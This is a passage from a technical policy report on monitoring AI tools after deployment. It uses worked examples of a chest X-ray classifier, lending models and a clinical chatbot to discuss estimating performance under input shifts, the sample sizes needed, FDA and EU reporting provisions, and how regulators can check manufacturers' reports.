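A manufacturer can estimate a shift's effect on performance without new diagnoses, but only by making assumptions about the shift. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states that such estimates are feasible only with additional constraints of this kind.

*Reweighting* applies old results to the new mix. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes weighting each labeled reference case by its kind's new share of the inputs divided by its old share. In the X-ray data, an outpatient exam counts as 0.6 of an exam, an emergency exam as 1.5 and an inpatient exam as 1.25. The weighted error rate is 7.8%, the same as in the middle column of the table.

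The method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and that the weights cover every input that matters. Here the estimate is 0.9 points too low because weights based on source alone don't account for machine type. Weighting by both source and machine type would give the correct figure, 8.7%. But finer weights rely on fewer cases. Emergency exams from portable machines were 6% of the approval data and are 18% of exams now. If the approval test set had 1,000 exams, only 60 of them would represent that 18%.

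*Confidence-based estimation* calculates the expected error rate from the tool's own probabilities. An answer with 95% confidence counts as a 5% chance of error. If the tool's confidence is 95% on 900 exams and 60% on another 100, the expected number of errors is 900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.40 = 85, or 8.5%. This could detect the problem with portable images if the tool's confidence is lower on them. The method requires the probabilities to be accurate for current patients, which is part of what the manufacturer wants to find out. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), it fails under concept drift because a model's confidence can stay high on answers that are now wrong.

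Uncorrected confidence can be very misleading. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested many versions of the method, including on altered photographs from a standard collection. When the researchers used the model's confidence without correcting it, their estimates of its performance on individual classes were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average. The best versions, which corrected the confidence separately for each class, reduced this error to 8.5 points, still several times the 1.9-point change in the X-ray tool's error rate. Performance is especially difficult to estimate for rare classes, which include many diseases.

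The answer may also depend on the measure of harm. Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways and tried to use unlabeled data to predict the damage. The average shift in the models' probabilities best predicted the change in the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the true outcomes. Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average damage from other alterations. But for the loss in AUROC, the same signal was 63% worse than guessing the average. A signal that predicts one measure well therefore can't be assumed to predict another.

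Manufacturers can also simulate a shift on cases with known diagnoses. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) does this for changes in scanner and patient sex. Across several chest X-ray shifts, the simulated changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional method. Scanner changes reduced performance more than demographic changes, whose effects were also harder to predict. The approach is suited to shifts whose cause is known. *A global log for medical AI* reports that after the shift in a blood test at Clalit, analysts reran the risk model on each three months of data, with and without a correction for the shifted values, to see how much its predictions changed.

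All these figures are forecasts. The manufacturer should label them as such, state the assumption behind each one and replace them when diagnoses arrive.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Lenders wait months or years to learn who will repay, and the first outcomes are rarely typical. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans, of which 150 will eventually default. After a year, 60 borrowers have defaulted, 140 have repaid early and 800 are still paying. The default rate among finished loans is 60/200 = 30%, twice the eventual rate of 15%. If the lender instead counts every unfinished loan as good, the rate is 6%.

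This problem affects the LendingClub result. The public data contain only loans whose outcomes were settled by an undocumented date, so the rise in recorded defaults may partly reflect which of the 2016 loans had finished by then. The audit protocol's developers could not distinguish this effect from a real change in borrowers.

The usual remedy is to compare loans at the same age, for example by comparing the share of each year's loans in default after 12 months. A report should also give the date the firm collected the outcomes and the share of cases that had an outcome by then. For the X-ray tool, the cases confirmed first may be mostly severe, so the first month's error rate could differ from the final one even if nothing has changed.

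### Outcomes known only for some cases

A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its performance figures cover only people the model or a loan officer considered safe enough. If the bank lowers its cutoff score, it begins lending to people for whom it has no recent results. Statistical methods known as *reject inference* estimate the missing outcomes, but they rely on an assumption about how rejected applicants differ from approved ones. A bank can test the assumption by approving a small random sample of people just below the cutoff, though this will lead to some extra defaults.

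Doctors follow up flagged exams more closely than unflagged ones. Take the earlier example in which 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the tool flags 90 of them along with 90 healthy patients. If doctors investigate only the 180 flagged exams, they find 90 cases and none that the tool missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If they also check a random tenth of the 820 unflagged exams, they would expect to find one of the 10 missed cases. Because they checked only a tenth of those exams, that case should count as ten, which gives the correct sensitivity of 90/(90 + 10) = 90%. Counting it as one would give 90/91, or about 99%.

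Random checks are more necessary when a tool works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that when radiologists no longer read the exams that AI calls normal, hospitals lose their usual way of finding disagreements. It proposes that radiologists report a random selection of those exams.

The sample also has to change with the population. Kore and colleagues warn that an evaluation can become invalid if its sampling does not adjust to drift. If the X-ray manufacturer still chose exams to check in the old proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, it would measure an error rate of 7.4% and miss most of the rise to 8.7%.

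### Outcomes changed by the tool

Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, suggest comparing a tool's output with the radiologist's final report instead of measuring its accuracy directly. This takes little extra work because the reports already exist. But radiologists often see the tool's output before writing their reports. Suppose the tool is wrong on 10% of emergency exams and radiologists accept three in ten of its mistakes. The comparison would show an error rate of 7%, which looks better than the 8% in the approval data. If a busier emergency department led radiologists to check the tool less carefully, its apparent accuracy would improve.

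The manufacturer can avoid this by having radiologists read a random sample without seeing the tool's output. Hospitals could also record a radiologist's opinion before showing them the output, though this takes time and changes how people work. At a minimum, the report should state whether the people who supplied the diagnoses had seen the tool's output.

A prediction can also change what happens to the patient. If a model predicts that someone is likely to enter hospital, and a nurse's visit prevents it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. A useful model may therefore seem to get worse as nurses act on more of its predictions. Other events can also affect the outcome. In the veterans' data, some of the fall in hospital admissions during the pandemic may have come from sick people staying away, so an algorithm could correctly identify who was ill but wrongly predict who would be admitted.

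### How many diagnoses each segment needs

The X-ray tool's within-segment effect depends on one comparison, 10% error among current emergency exams against 8% in the approval data. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* exams, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Emergency exams with a diagnosis | Margin of error | Plausible range for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 7.1% to 12.9% |
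| 2,000 | ±1.3 points | 8.7% to 11.3% |

With 400 diagnoses, the manufacturer cannot rule out that the rate is still 8%. Emergency exams are 45% of the total, so the within-segment effect would be 0.9 percentage points, plus or minus 1.3. With 2,000 diagnoses, the manufacturer could rule out 8%. It would need about 1,500 diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size.

These ranges treat the approval figure as exact. If the approval study had only 300 emergency exams, its 8% figure has a margin of error of ±3.1 points, and no number of new diagnoses could establish a 2-point rise. A regulator that expects to monitor a segment after approval therefore has a reason to ask for enough cases from that segment in the approval study.

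The same difficulty arises in real studies. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* tested a model for patients with infected heart valves or linings on 123 later patients. The model predicted that 27.3% would die within 180 days, and the estimated death rate was 34.7%. A gap of about 7 points would matter to doctors, but the 95% range ran from 2.4 points below the prediction to 18.8 points above it.

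Estimating the rate of missed disease requires even larger samples than estimating overall error. If one emergency patient in ten has pneumonia, 2,000 exams contain about 200 cases, and a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points. Splitting the 2,000 exams evenly among ten hospitals would leave 200 per hospital, and each hospital's error rate would have the same margin.

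The manufacturer can save effort by choosing how many exams to check from each source. A simple random sample would need about 4,400 exams to include 2,000 emergency ones. Checking 2,000 emergency exams and a few hundred from each other source would take much less work, and the manufacturer could still calculate the overall error rate by weighting each source's error rate by its actual share of exams.

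The manufacturer should also decide beforehand how much deterioration it will tolerate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that makes performance excessively worse than under normal conditions, and tests for it repeatedly while controlling false alarms. With a tolerance of one point for emergency exams, even the 2,000 diagnoses would be inconclusive, because their range begins at 8.7%, which is within that tolerance. The manufacturer should then report the 10% with its range and state that it has not shown the tool to be within tolerance. "No statistically significant breach of the tolerance" would be true, but a hospital could easily take it to mean that the tool had passed, even though its error rate on emergency exams has risen.

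## Reporting on generative systems with open-ended inputs

The X-ray tool accepts one kind of input, so its manufacturer can decide in advance to count exams by source, scanner and age. A generative AI system accepts almost anything a user types. Suppose ten hospitals use an assistant that answers clinicians' questions, and its manufacturer sorts the conversations by topic.

| Topic | Tests before launch | A year later |
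|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 60% | 40% |
| Diagnosis | 20% | 20% |
| Mental health | 5% | 20% |
| Letters and notes | 10% | 10% |
| Unclassified | 5% | 10% |

If the assistant is approved to help clinicians find and apply medical information, every topic in the table falls within its approved purpose. The clinicians' new use of the assistant is then not misuse, so a check for misuse would not detect the change. If the assistant were approved only to calculate doses, most of the conversations would now fall outside its approved purpose.

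### What counts as an input

The assistant's inputs include typed questions, attached files such as laboratory reports, and *tool results*, which are the text it gets back when it searches a drug database or a patient's record. The table covers only the topics of conversation. If a hospital switched to another drug database, the same searches would return different text, but the table would not change. The manufacturer can track files and tool results by counting file types, searches of each database, failed searches and database versions.

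The assistant also affects its own inputs. A clinician's second message depends on the assistant's first answer, and the assistant may select which searches to run, whereas the X-ray tool has no effect on who comes to the emergency department. A new model version could therefore change the input population even if the same clinicians asked about the same patients. The manufacturer should list the dates of model updates next to the monthly shares.

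The result also depends on whether the manufacturer counts conversations or messages. Suppose 80 conversations about doses have two messages each and 20 about mental health have twelve each. Mental health then accounts for 20% of conversations but 60% of messages (240 of 400). Labeling each conversation once can hide a change of subject, for example when a clinician asks about the dose of an antidepressant and then describes a patient's suicidal thoughts.

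### The FDA's discussion paper

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, covers products like this assistant. The agency says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change. The FDA accepts that it may be "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). It considers testing these devices somewhat like doctors, with an exam, a period of observed practice and checks afterwards.

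Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible parts of monitoring after launch:

- The manufacturer repeats the original benchmark tests at intervals and compares the scores with thresholds set beforehand.
- Clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs.
- The manufacturer monitors for drift in performance caused by changes in the input population, the data environment or the components of the model.

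The third part names the input population directly, which the FDA's guidance on change plans does not do when it mentions drift. But it includes the population only as a possible cause of worse performance, not as something to describe.

The first two parts measure different things. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer in 4% of conversations about doses, 12% of those about mental health and 6% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 5.1% with the mix of topics in the original tests and 6.4% with the current mix. Repeating the original tests would still give 5.1%, because the test questions have not changed. A clinician review of current conversations could find the 6.4% rate if the sample were large enough. But repeating the tests would be the better way to notice if the supplier of the underlying model made it worse at calculating doses. A manufacturer that did both could often tell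 a change in the assistant from a change in its use.

The FDA also considers pre-launch testing of whether a device stays within its scope during long conversations. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the related example of a conversation that begins with general information and becomes more directive. Pre-launch testing shows how the device responds when a user leads it outside its scope, but measuring how often users do so requires data from actual use.

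The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers obtain FDA clearance, supports this exchange in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It argues that studies before launch test one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. The argument is a good one in the case of the clinical assistant, since nobody knew before launch that a fifth of its conversations would concern mental health. But monitoring would reveal a problem with those conversations only if the manufacturer examined enough of them, and clinicians would be relying on the answers in the meantime. The FDA would also gain little from the exchange if manufacturers kept the findings in their own files, as they do with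 most findings now.

Innolitics has proposed nightly tests on artificial cases made to resemble each site's data. These tests could detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. They would miss the rise in mental health questions unless the manufacturer kept updating the cases to match what clinicians were asking.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has long said it could accept such an exchange for some devices but has been reluctant to do so. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not specified how much monitoring each level of risk would require, and that formal policy could take months or years.

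### The comments

The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026. It received more than 500, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. On monitoring, commenters disagreed mainly about how much to require and who should be responsible.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants monitoring and other controls to increase gradually with risk, without jumps between categories. It also asks the FDA to evaluate devices on specific clinical tasks instead of general "competency". That would help with reporting, because the tasks tested before launch could also serve as the categories to count afterwards. The Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and also strengthen surveillance, according to the headline on its letter at Targeted News Service, so it appears to reject the exchange that Innolitics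 favors.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers argued for this position. But a hospital may hold the conversations and have good reasons not to share them. A manufacturer can hardly answer for a change in use that it cannot detect, so it would need at least summary figures from each hospital.

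Similar disagreements arose over the FDA's 2025 request for comment on monitoring AI devices in general. Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposed universal monitoring requirements and preferred to rely on existing quality rules, while patients asked for stronger reporting. In a letter written before the August 2026 paper, the hospital association AHA suggested adding reporting fields for describing differences between a tool's training data and the population it serves.

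### The EU code of practice and US bank guidance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, those the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Developers that sign it commit to monitoring their models after release. The suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use and analyzing logs while preserving privacy.

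These developers also send the Commission's AI Office a *model report*, which must describe the model's past and expected use. A material change in use can be a reason to update the report, and developers generally have to update it at least every six months for their most capable models. This is one of the few official reporting provisions under which a regulator receives a description of use without asking for it. But the code does not prescribe categories, sample sizes or a comparison with an earlier period, so a developer could describe use in a single paragraph.

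The code also focuses on very large harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so a shift in users' questions from drug doses to mental health would probably not count as material. The commitments bind the developer of the underlying model, which may know little about an assistant that another firm built with it.

In US banking, SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. If customers began asking a bank's chatbot about missed payments instead of account balances, the bank would have no specific instruction to look for the change or report it.

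### Summarizing conversations without publishing them

A manufacturer can report on use without letting the regulator, or even its own staff, read conversations. For the clinical assistant, the process could have five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of each month's conversations and remove names, dates of birth and other identifying details.
2. Have a language model write a short description of each one, such as "dose of a blood thinner for a patient with kidney disease", and assign it a topic from a fixed list.
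3. Turn the descriptions into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and group similar ones. This step, *clustering*, can reveal uses that are not on the list. A language model then names each group.
4. Withhold any group below a minimum size, for example 50 conversations and 20 different users, and check the names of the remaining groups for private details.
5. Publish each topic's share of the sample and repeat the count every month with the same list.

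The minimum number of users matters because one clinician could have 50 conversations about the same patient. If the manufacturer withheld the count for one topic but published the total and the counts for every other topic, a reader could recover the missing count by subtraction. The manufacturer should therefore combine small topics into a single line, and if only one topic is too small, combine it with another.

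Privacy rules that set a minimum number of conversations for publishing a topic limit what a small hospital can report. If the hospital has 2,000 conversations a month, a topic that comes up in 1% of them has only 20, which is below the minimum. Ten similar hospitals together would have 200, enough to publish, but the manufacturer could not show it if most of them came from one hospital.

The language model still processes the conversations, so the summaries do not remove every privacy concern. A hospital could run steps 1 to 4 on its own computers and send only the counts to the manufacturer. Hospitals that wanted to combine their small groups would need to share counts below the minimum with someone they trusted.

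Anthropic's usage analysis system, Clio, works in a broadly similar way. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) tested it on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is encouraging, but artificial conversations are probably tidier than notes written by a tired doctor.

### What developers have published

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, which the researchers combined into seven broad topics. No person read the messages. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the share of messages about writing fell from 36% to 24%, while the share seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

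They checked the model's labels against people's judgments on 149 messages from a public collection. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the most common human answer was 0.83 for whether a message concerned work and 0.56 for its broad topic. People also disagreed with one another about topics, so the lower score was partly due to the categories.

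Anthropic's *Economic Index* matches conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. In its September 2025 edition, which used a million conversations from August, education tasks accounted for 12.4% of use, up from 9.3% around the start of the year. Other developers could use the list too, because it comes from outside the company. But it describes jobs, so it is a poor fit for conversations in which people ask a chatbot about their own anxiety.

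Both reports show that a developer can measure a change in use on a large scale and publish it. They are less useful as evidence about hospitals. The ChatGPT study covers consumer accounts and excludes deleted conversations and users who opted out of training on their conversations. If people are more likely to delete sensitive conversations, the study would understate sensitive uses, much as the count of accepted X-rays understated the shift toward sicker patients.

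### What the summaries miss

Harmful uses can be so rare that they do not appear in a table of topics. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have about a 60% chance of containing none. At ChatGPT's scale, that rate still amounts to a very large number of messages, so a developer needs to search for such cases separately and publish that search's error rates.

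Errors by the labeling model matter most for these rare uses. Suppose 0.1% of the clinical assistant's conversations involve a patient in immediate danger. The labeling model recognizes 90% of them but wrongly gives the same label to 0.5% of other conversations. The reported share would be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 99.9% ≈ 0.59%

About 85% of the labeled conversations would be false alarms. If the true share doubled to 0.2%, the reported share would rise only to 0.68%, so a reader could mistake the doubling for a small increase.

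The distortion is smaller for common topics. If the labeling model recognized 90% of mental health conversations and wrongly labeled 3% of other conversations as mental health, a true rise from 5% to 20% would appear as a rise from 7.4% to 20.4%. A new labeling model could change the measured shares even if use stayed the same. The manufacturer can check for this by running the old and new models on the same month's conversations. The FDA asks in its discussion paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and such agents would need the same checks.

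Developers also change their categories. In the 2025 ChatGPT study, 5.7% of messages fell under health, fitness, beauty or self-care. In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* reported that more than 5% of messages were about healthcare. A question about skin cream might belong only in the first category and one about health insurance only in the second, so readers can't tell from these figures whether people were asking ChatGPT about their health more often.

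Figures from different developers are even harder to compare. Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations in a 2025 analysis as emotional support, advice, coaching or companionship. In the ChatGPT study, 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The two companies' users may have different habits, or the companies may have counted different things.

### Which of the five questions these reports can answer

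Developers can already report which topics became more or less common and by how much, provided they include the sample size and the labeling errors. They can sometimes report which segments these changes occurred in, since they can usually break figures down by country or product but often don't know whether a user is a nurse, a patient or a student. The maker of the clinical assistant could break its figures down further if hospitals labeled each account with a role and department.

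The cause of a change in inputs is usually a guess. In the ChatGPT study, technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% to 5% of messages in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to dedicated coding tools and other ways of using the models. If so, the change was in where people asked, as when patients go to a new outpatient clinic that doesn't use the X-ray tool. Figures from the other products could help confirm this explanation.

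Topic shares do not show the effect on performance, because the label "mental health" does not indicate whether the answer was right. The clinician reviews that the FDA is considering could measure this effect, but random samples would have to be large. In a review of 200 conversations, about 40 would concern mental health, and an error rate of 12% would have a margin of about 10 percentage points. The manufacturer could instead review 400 mental health conversations, which would reduce the margin to about 3 points. As with the X-ray tool, the size of the baseline sample also matters, because 1,000 original test conversations would include only 50 about mental health.

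### Would a fixed list of topics make reports comparable?

A fixed list with an "unclassified" line lets a reader calculate the smallest and largest change that could have occurred. In the clinical assistant's original tests, between 5% and 10% of conversations concerned mental health, depending on how many of the unclassified ones did. A year later, the share was between 20% and 30%. If the other labels are correct, the share rose by between 10 and 25 percentage points, so the regulator can be confident that the increase was real.

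The same calculation is less reassuring for diagnosis. Its measured share stayed at 20%, but its true share could have fallen by as much as 5 points or risen by as much as 10. These ranges widen as the unclassified share grows. When that happens, the manufacturer should look for new uses within the unclassified group, either by clustering or with the methods that produce written descriptions of differences.

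Topic shares don't show changes within a topic. If the mental health questions shifted from sleep problems to crises, their share could remain at 20% while the risk increased greatly. The manufacturer could keep the main topics fixed so that reports stay comparable, and let the subtopics change as clustering finds new ones.

A common list of topics would not be enough to compare two manufacturers. One might file a question about an antidepressant dose under drug doses and the other under mental health. If such questions made up 8% of conversations, the same use could appear as 20% mental health in one report and 28% in the other. The manufacturers would need written rules for overlapping topics and a shared set of labeled test conversations on which each could publish its labeling model's errors. They would also need to both count either messages or conversations.

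Even a good list of categories will need revision as people find new uses. The manufacturer can keep reports comparable by classifying one month of conversations under both lists. If mental health accounts for 20% of conversations under the old list and 16% under the new one, readers know that the 4-point drop comes from the new definitions, not from a change in how clinicians use the system.

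## What a regulator can demand and how it can check the answer

An inspector could verify some statements about the X-ray tool with a spreadsheet, but others would stay uncertain even with every file that the manufacturer and the hospitals hold. A regulator should ask for different things for these two kinds of statement, because firms will write whatever sounds safest if they are told to prove something that can't be proven.

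### Three groups of demands

| Group | Statements | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputable from retained records | The reference population, each segment's share, missing and rejected inputs, error rates by segment with margins of error | Whether the figures follow from the records |
| Dependent on assumptions | The kind of shift, the division of a change among causes, performance estimates made without diagnoses | Whether the figures follow from the stated assumptions, and how much they move under others |
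| Impossible to certify | That the list of causes is complete, that nothing else changed | What the firm looked for, and how large a change it could have missed |

A regulator can make shares and error rates compulsory because they are simple arithmetic, and two people with the same records should get the same answer. The records may still be wrong. If a hospital's clerks enter urgent outpatient visits as emergencies, an inspector would get the same wrong share. The regulator can treat error rates this way only if the manufacturer has kept the diagnoses and a note of how it chose which exams to check.

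Assumptions need different treatment. The earlier estimate that pneumonia had risen to 20% of patients assumed that the false positive rate had stayed at 10%. An inspector can't confirm that rate from unlabeled images, but can ask for the estimate under other values. With a false positive rate of 8% the estimate would be 22%, and with 12% it would be 18%. A regulator could require the report to state the assumption, the resulting estimate, the estimates under at least two other values, and the date by which diagnoses will replace the estimate.

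A manufacturer cannot prove that nothing else changed, because some variables always go unrecorded. The statement "we found no other change" is much more useful if the manufacturer also reports how large a change its checks could have missed. For example, comparing 10,000 exams from each period gives about an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point change in a segment that initially made up 50% of exams. If radiologists look for a fault in 300 randomly chosen images and find none, the fault could still affect up to about 1% of images.

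### Who holds the data

No single organization could write the whole report on the X-ray tool. The manufacturer has the approval test set and the history of its software. The hospitals know where each patient came from, the final diagnosis and when they bought new machines. The maker of a scanner may be the only one who knows what a software update did to the images. Banks are better placed because they hold both the applications and the repayment records, but a bank that buys its scoring model may never have seen the development sample.

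A regulator with power over the manufacturer alone will learn only what the hospitals have agreed to share, so a lot depends on the contract between them. For the X-ray tool, the contract could oblige the hospital to:

- send monthly counts of exams by source and machine type, including exams the tool rejected
- report new scanners, software updates and changes in referral rules
- keep the underlying records until the regulator has had time to examine the next report
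- have radiologists read a random sample of exams without seeing the tool's output
- let the regulator or an independent auditor inspect the records.

In return, the manufacturer could give the hospital its approval results by segment and announce every change to the software or its decision threshold. A contract should also leave the hospital free to tell others how well the tool performs.

Hospitals have the most influence before they buy. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, advises buyers to ask whose data the developer used to build and test a device. He compares the disclosure he wants to a nutrition label. He also suggests asking which other hospitals use the device and whether their settings are comparable. A hospital that asked these questions about the X-ray tool would learn on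 the first day how much its patients differed from those in the approval data.

Many hospitals could not do much more at present than count exams by source each month. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a survey in which 93% of health systems used AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. The monthly count needs no such environment, but a blind reading of 2,000 X-rays takes a lot of organization.

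A regulator doesn't always need copies of patient records. In the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which looks for safety problems with drugs and other medical products, insurers and healthcare providers keep their own data in a common format, and analysts send them questions. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from a US health policy think tank, calls this a valuable blueprint for AI devices but says Sentinel may not suit these devices, because their performance depends so much on local patients and procedures. For the X-ray tool, an inspector could send each hospital the same short program to count exams by source and return only the totals.

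### Small groups and missing attributes

The more finely a table divides patients, the more likely it is to identify someone. If a small hospital X-rayed only one inpatient over 90 on its portable machine in June, anyone who knew the patient could tell from an error recorded in that cell that the tool misread the X-ray. Running totals can reveal just as much, since a rise from 41 such patients at the end of May to 42 at the end of June shows that June had one.

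A regulator can ask for two versions of the table, a confidential one with every segment and a public one that merges small segments to protect privacy. The manufacturer should fix the merging rule in advance, since it could otherwise cite privacy to leave out a segment with bad results. A group too small to publish is usually too small to give a useful error rate, but it could then go unnoticed for years. The obvious remedy is to pool data from several hospitals, or from several years at one hospital.

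Some firms don't have data on the attribute a regulator cares about. US fair lending rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about their race, with some exceptions, notably mortgages, for which many lenders must collect it. For other loans, a lender has to estimate the racial mix of its applicants to tell whether it has changed.

A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then

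(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 75%

The estimate for a whole population depends on how the lender combines these probabilities. If each of 1,000 applicants has a 20% probability of being Black, the probabilities add up to 200 Black applicants. A lender that counted only people with a probability above 80% would report none. Switching from one rule to the other, or adopting newer census tables, could therefore make the applicants appear to change when they hadn't. The method is also least reliable in neighborhoods whose residents have changed since the last census, which is where a report most needs it. A regulator can demand such estimates, but should treat them as dependent on assumptions and require the same tables and rule for both periods.

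### How a true report can mislead

Suppose the X-ray manufacturer's plan allows the tool's error rate to rise at most one percentage point above the rate at approval, both overall and for each source of exam. The overall rate has risen from 6.8% to 8.7%, but the manufacturer could still truthfully write any of the following sentences.

| Choice | True but misleading statement | Check that would expose it |
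|---|---|---|
| Merge segments | "The PSI for exam source was 0.014." | Segments fixed in advance |
| Move the baseline | "No source's share changed by more than two points since last month." | Reference table archived at approval |
| Drop a segment | "The error rate was 7.1%, excluding portable images from emergency departments." | Recomputation on a sample of all exams |
| Choose the period | "The error rate averaged 7.8% over the year." | Independent test set with exams from every month |

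The merged segments and the monthly baseline both hide the same 20-point fall in the outpatient share. The sentence about portable images excludes the exams on which the tool does worst, which have tripled from 6% to 18% of all exams and have a 16% error rate. Without them, the current error rate is only 0.3 points above the published 6.8%, but the published rate includes them. The yearly average, calculated as if errors rose evenly from month to month, is within tolerance even though the error rate was above the limit by the end of the year.

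An analyst could make most of these choices honestly, for example by excluding portable images because they are hard to read, or averaging over a year to remove the effect of winter. A regulator would have trouble proving intent to mislead, but it doesn't have to if its checks work whether or not the analyst was honest.

A regulator can require the manufacturer to file its segments, exclusions, reporting dates, measures and tolerances before the reporting period begins. The manufacturer can change them later, but must then report the results under both the original and the revised choices. Early filing doesn't fix a plan that merged outpatient and emergency exams from the start, so someone has to read the plan critically when the manufacturer files it.

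At approval, the regulator archives its own reference table of exam counts and error rates for every segment, at the finest level of detail the manufacturer has. The table is a page or two long and contains no patient records. When the manufacturer adopts a new test set, the regulator adds a second table and keeps the first. The manufacturer can also deposit a digital fingerprint of the test set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single case.

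An inspector can check the manufacturer's count by recomputing it on a sample of exams. The inspector should draw the sample from the hospital's own list and look for each exam in the manufacturer's count, because a sample drawn only from the manufacturer's file would never reveal an exam that the manufacturer had left out. A small sample is enough to detect missing exams. If 18% of exams are missing from the count, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 98% of the time. If 5% are missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one over 99% of the time. Confirming a share takes a larger sample, because even 200 exams leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points around 45%.

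For an **independent test set**, an outside body, such as a university or a regulator's laboratory, collects a few hundred random exams each month, obtains diagnoses and runs the current version of the tool on them. The manufacturer can't select the months or tune the software to cases it has never seen. The outside body has to keep adding cases, because old ones can't show whether the patients have changed. This is the most expensive of the four checks, so a regulator would probably reserve it for tools whose errors do serious harm.

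### A report entry for the X-ray tool

A manufacturer could describe the quarter in two lines:

> Drift detected in source of exam (PSI 0.174). Within tolerance (0.25). No action required.

The statement is correct, but its tolerance is the customary cut-off for the population stability index (PSI), a threshold that has no connection with the tool's errors. An inspector could recompute the index, but would first have to ask the manufacturer which segments and baseline it used.

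A full entry for the same quarter fits on about a page. The exam counts, the check sample and the hospital events are invented to complete the example.

| Item | Entry | What an inspector would recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | July 1 to September 30. Ten hospitals sent 40,000 exams. | Whether 100 exams drawn from the hospitals' lists all appear in the count |
| Reference population | Approval test set of 10,000 exams, unchanged since approval. | The match with the archived table |
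| Missing and rejected exams | The tool rejected 800 exams (2%), at the same rate for each source. Every exam had a recorded source. | Rejections by source |
| Source of exam | Outpatient 50% → 30%, emergency 30% → 45%, inpatient 20% → 25%. In the first three months of use: 49%, 31%, 20%. | Each share, from hospital records |
| Machine type | Portable images rose from 20% to 40% of emergency exams. No change for other sources. | The shares, from the image files |
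| Other variables tested | Age and sex. No group's share changed by more than two points. | The same tests, including those that showed nothing |
| Error rates | Outpatient 4% → 4% (±1.2), emergency 8% → 10% (±1.3), inpatient 12% → 12% (±2.0). Overall 6.8% → 8.7% (±0.9). Radiologists read 1,000 outpatient, 2,000 emergency and 1,000 inpatient exams, chosen at random, without seeing the tool's output. | The error counts, the weights and the margins. A second radiologist rereads some of the exams |
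| Missed disease in emergency patients | 30 of 200 cases (15%), compared with 30 of 300 (10%) at approval. Too few cases to show whether the rate has risen. | Both counts |
| Tolerance | One point above approval. Emergency errors rose by 2.0 points (±1.6), so the manufacturer has not shown that the tool is within tolerance. | The difference, its margin and the tolerance in the plan |
| Kind of change | Error rates on emergency images are about the same as at approval for both fixed machines (6%) and portable ones (16%). The manufacturer attributes the rise to the mix of exams, assuming that its radiologists define disease as the approval study did. | The split, with other segments and in the other order |
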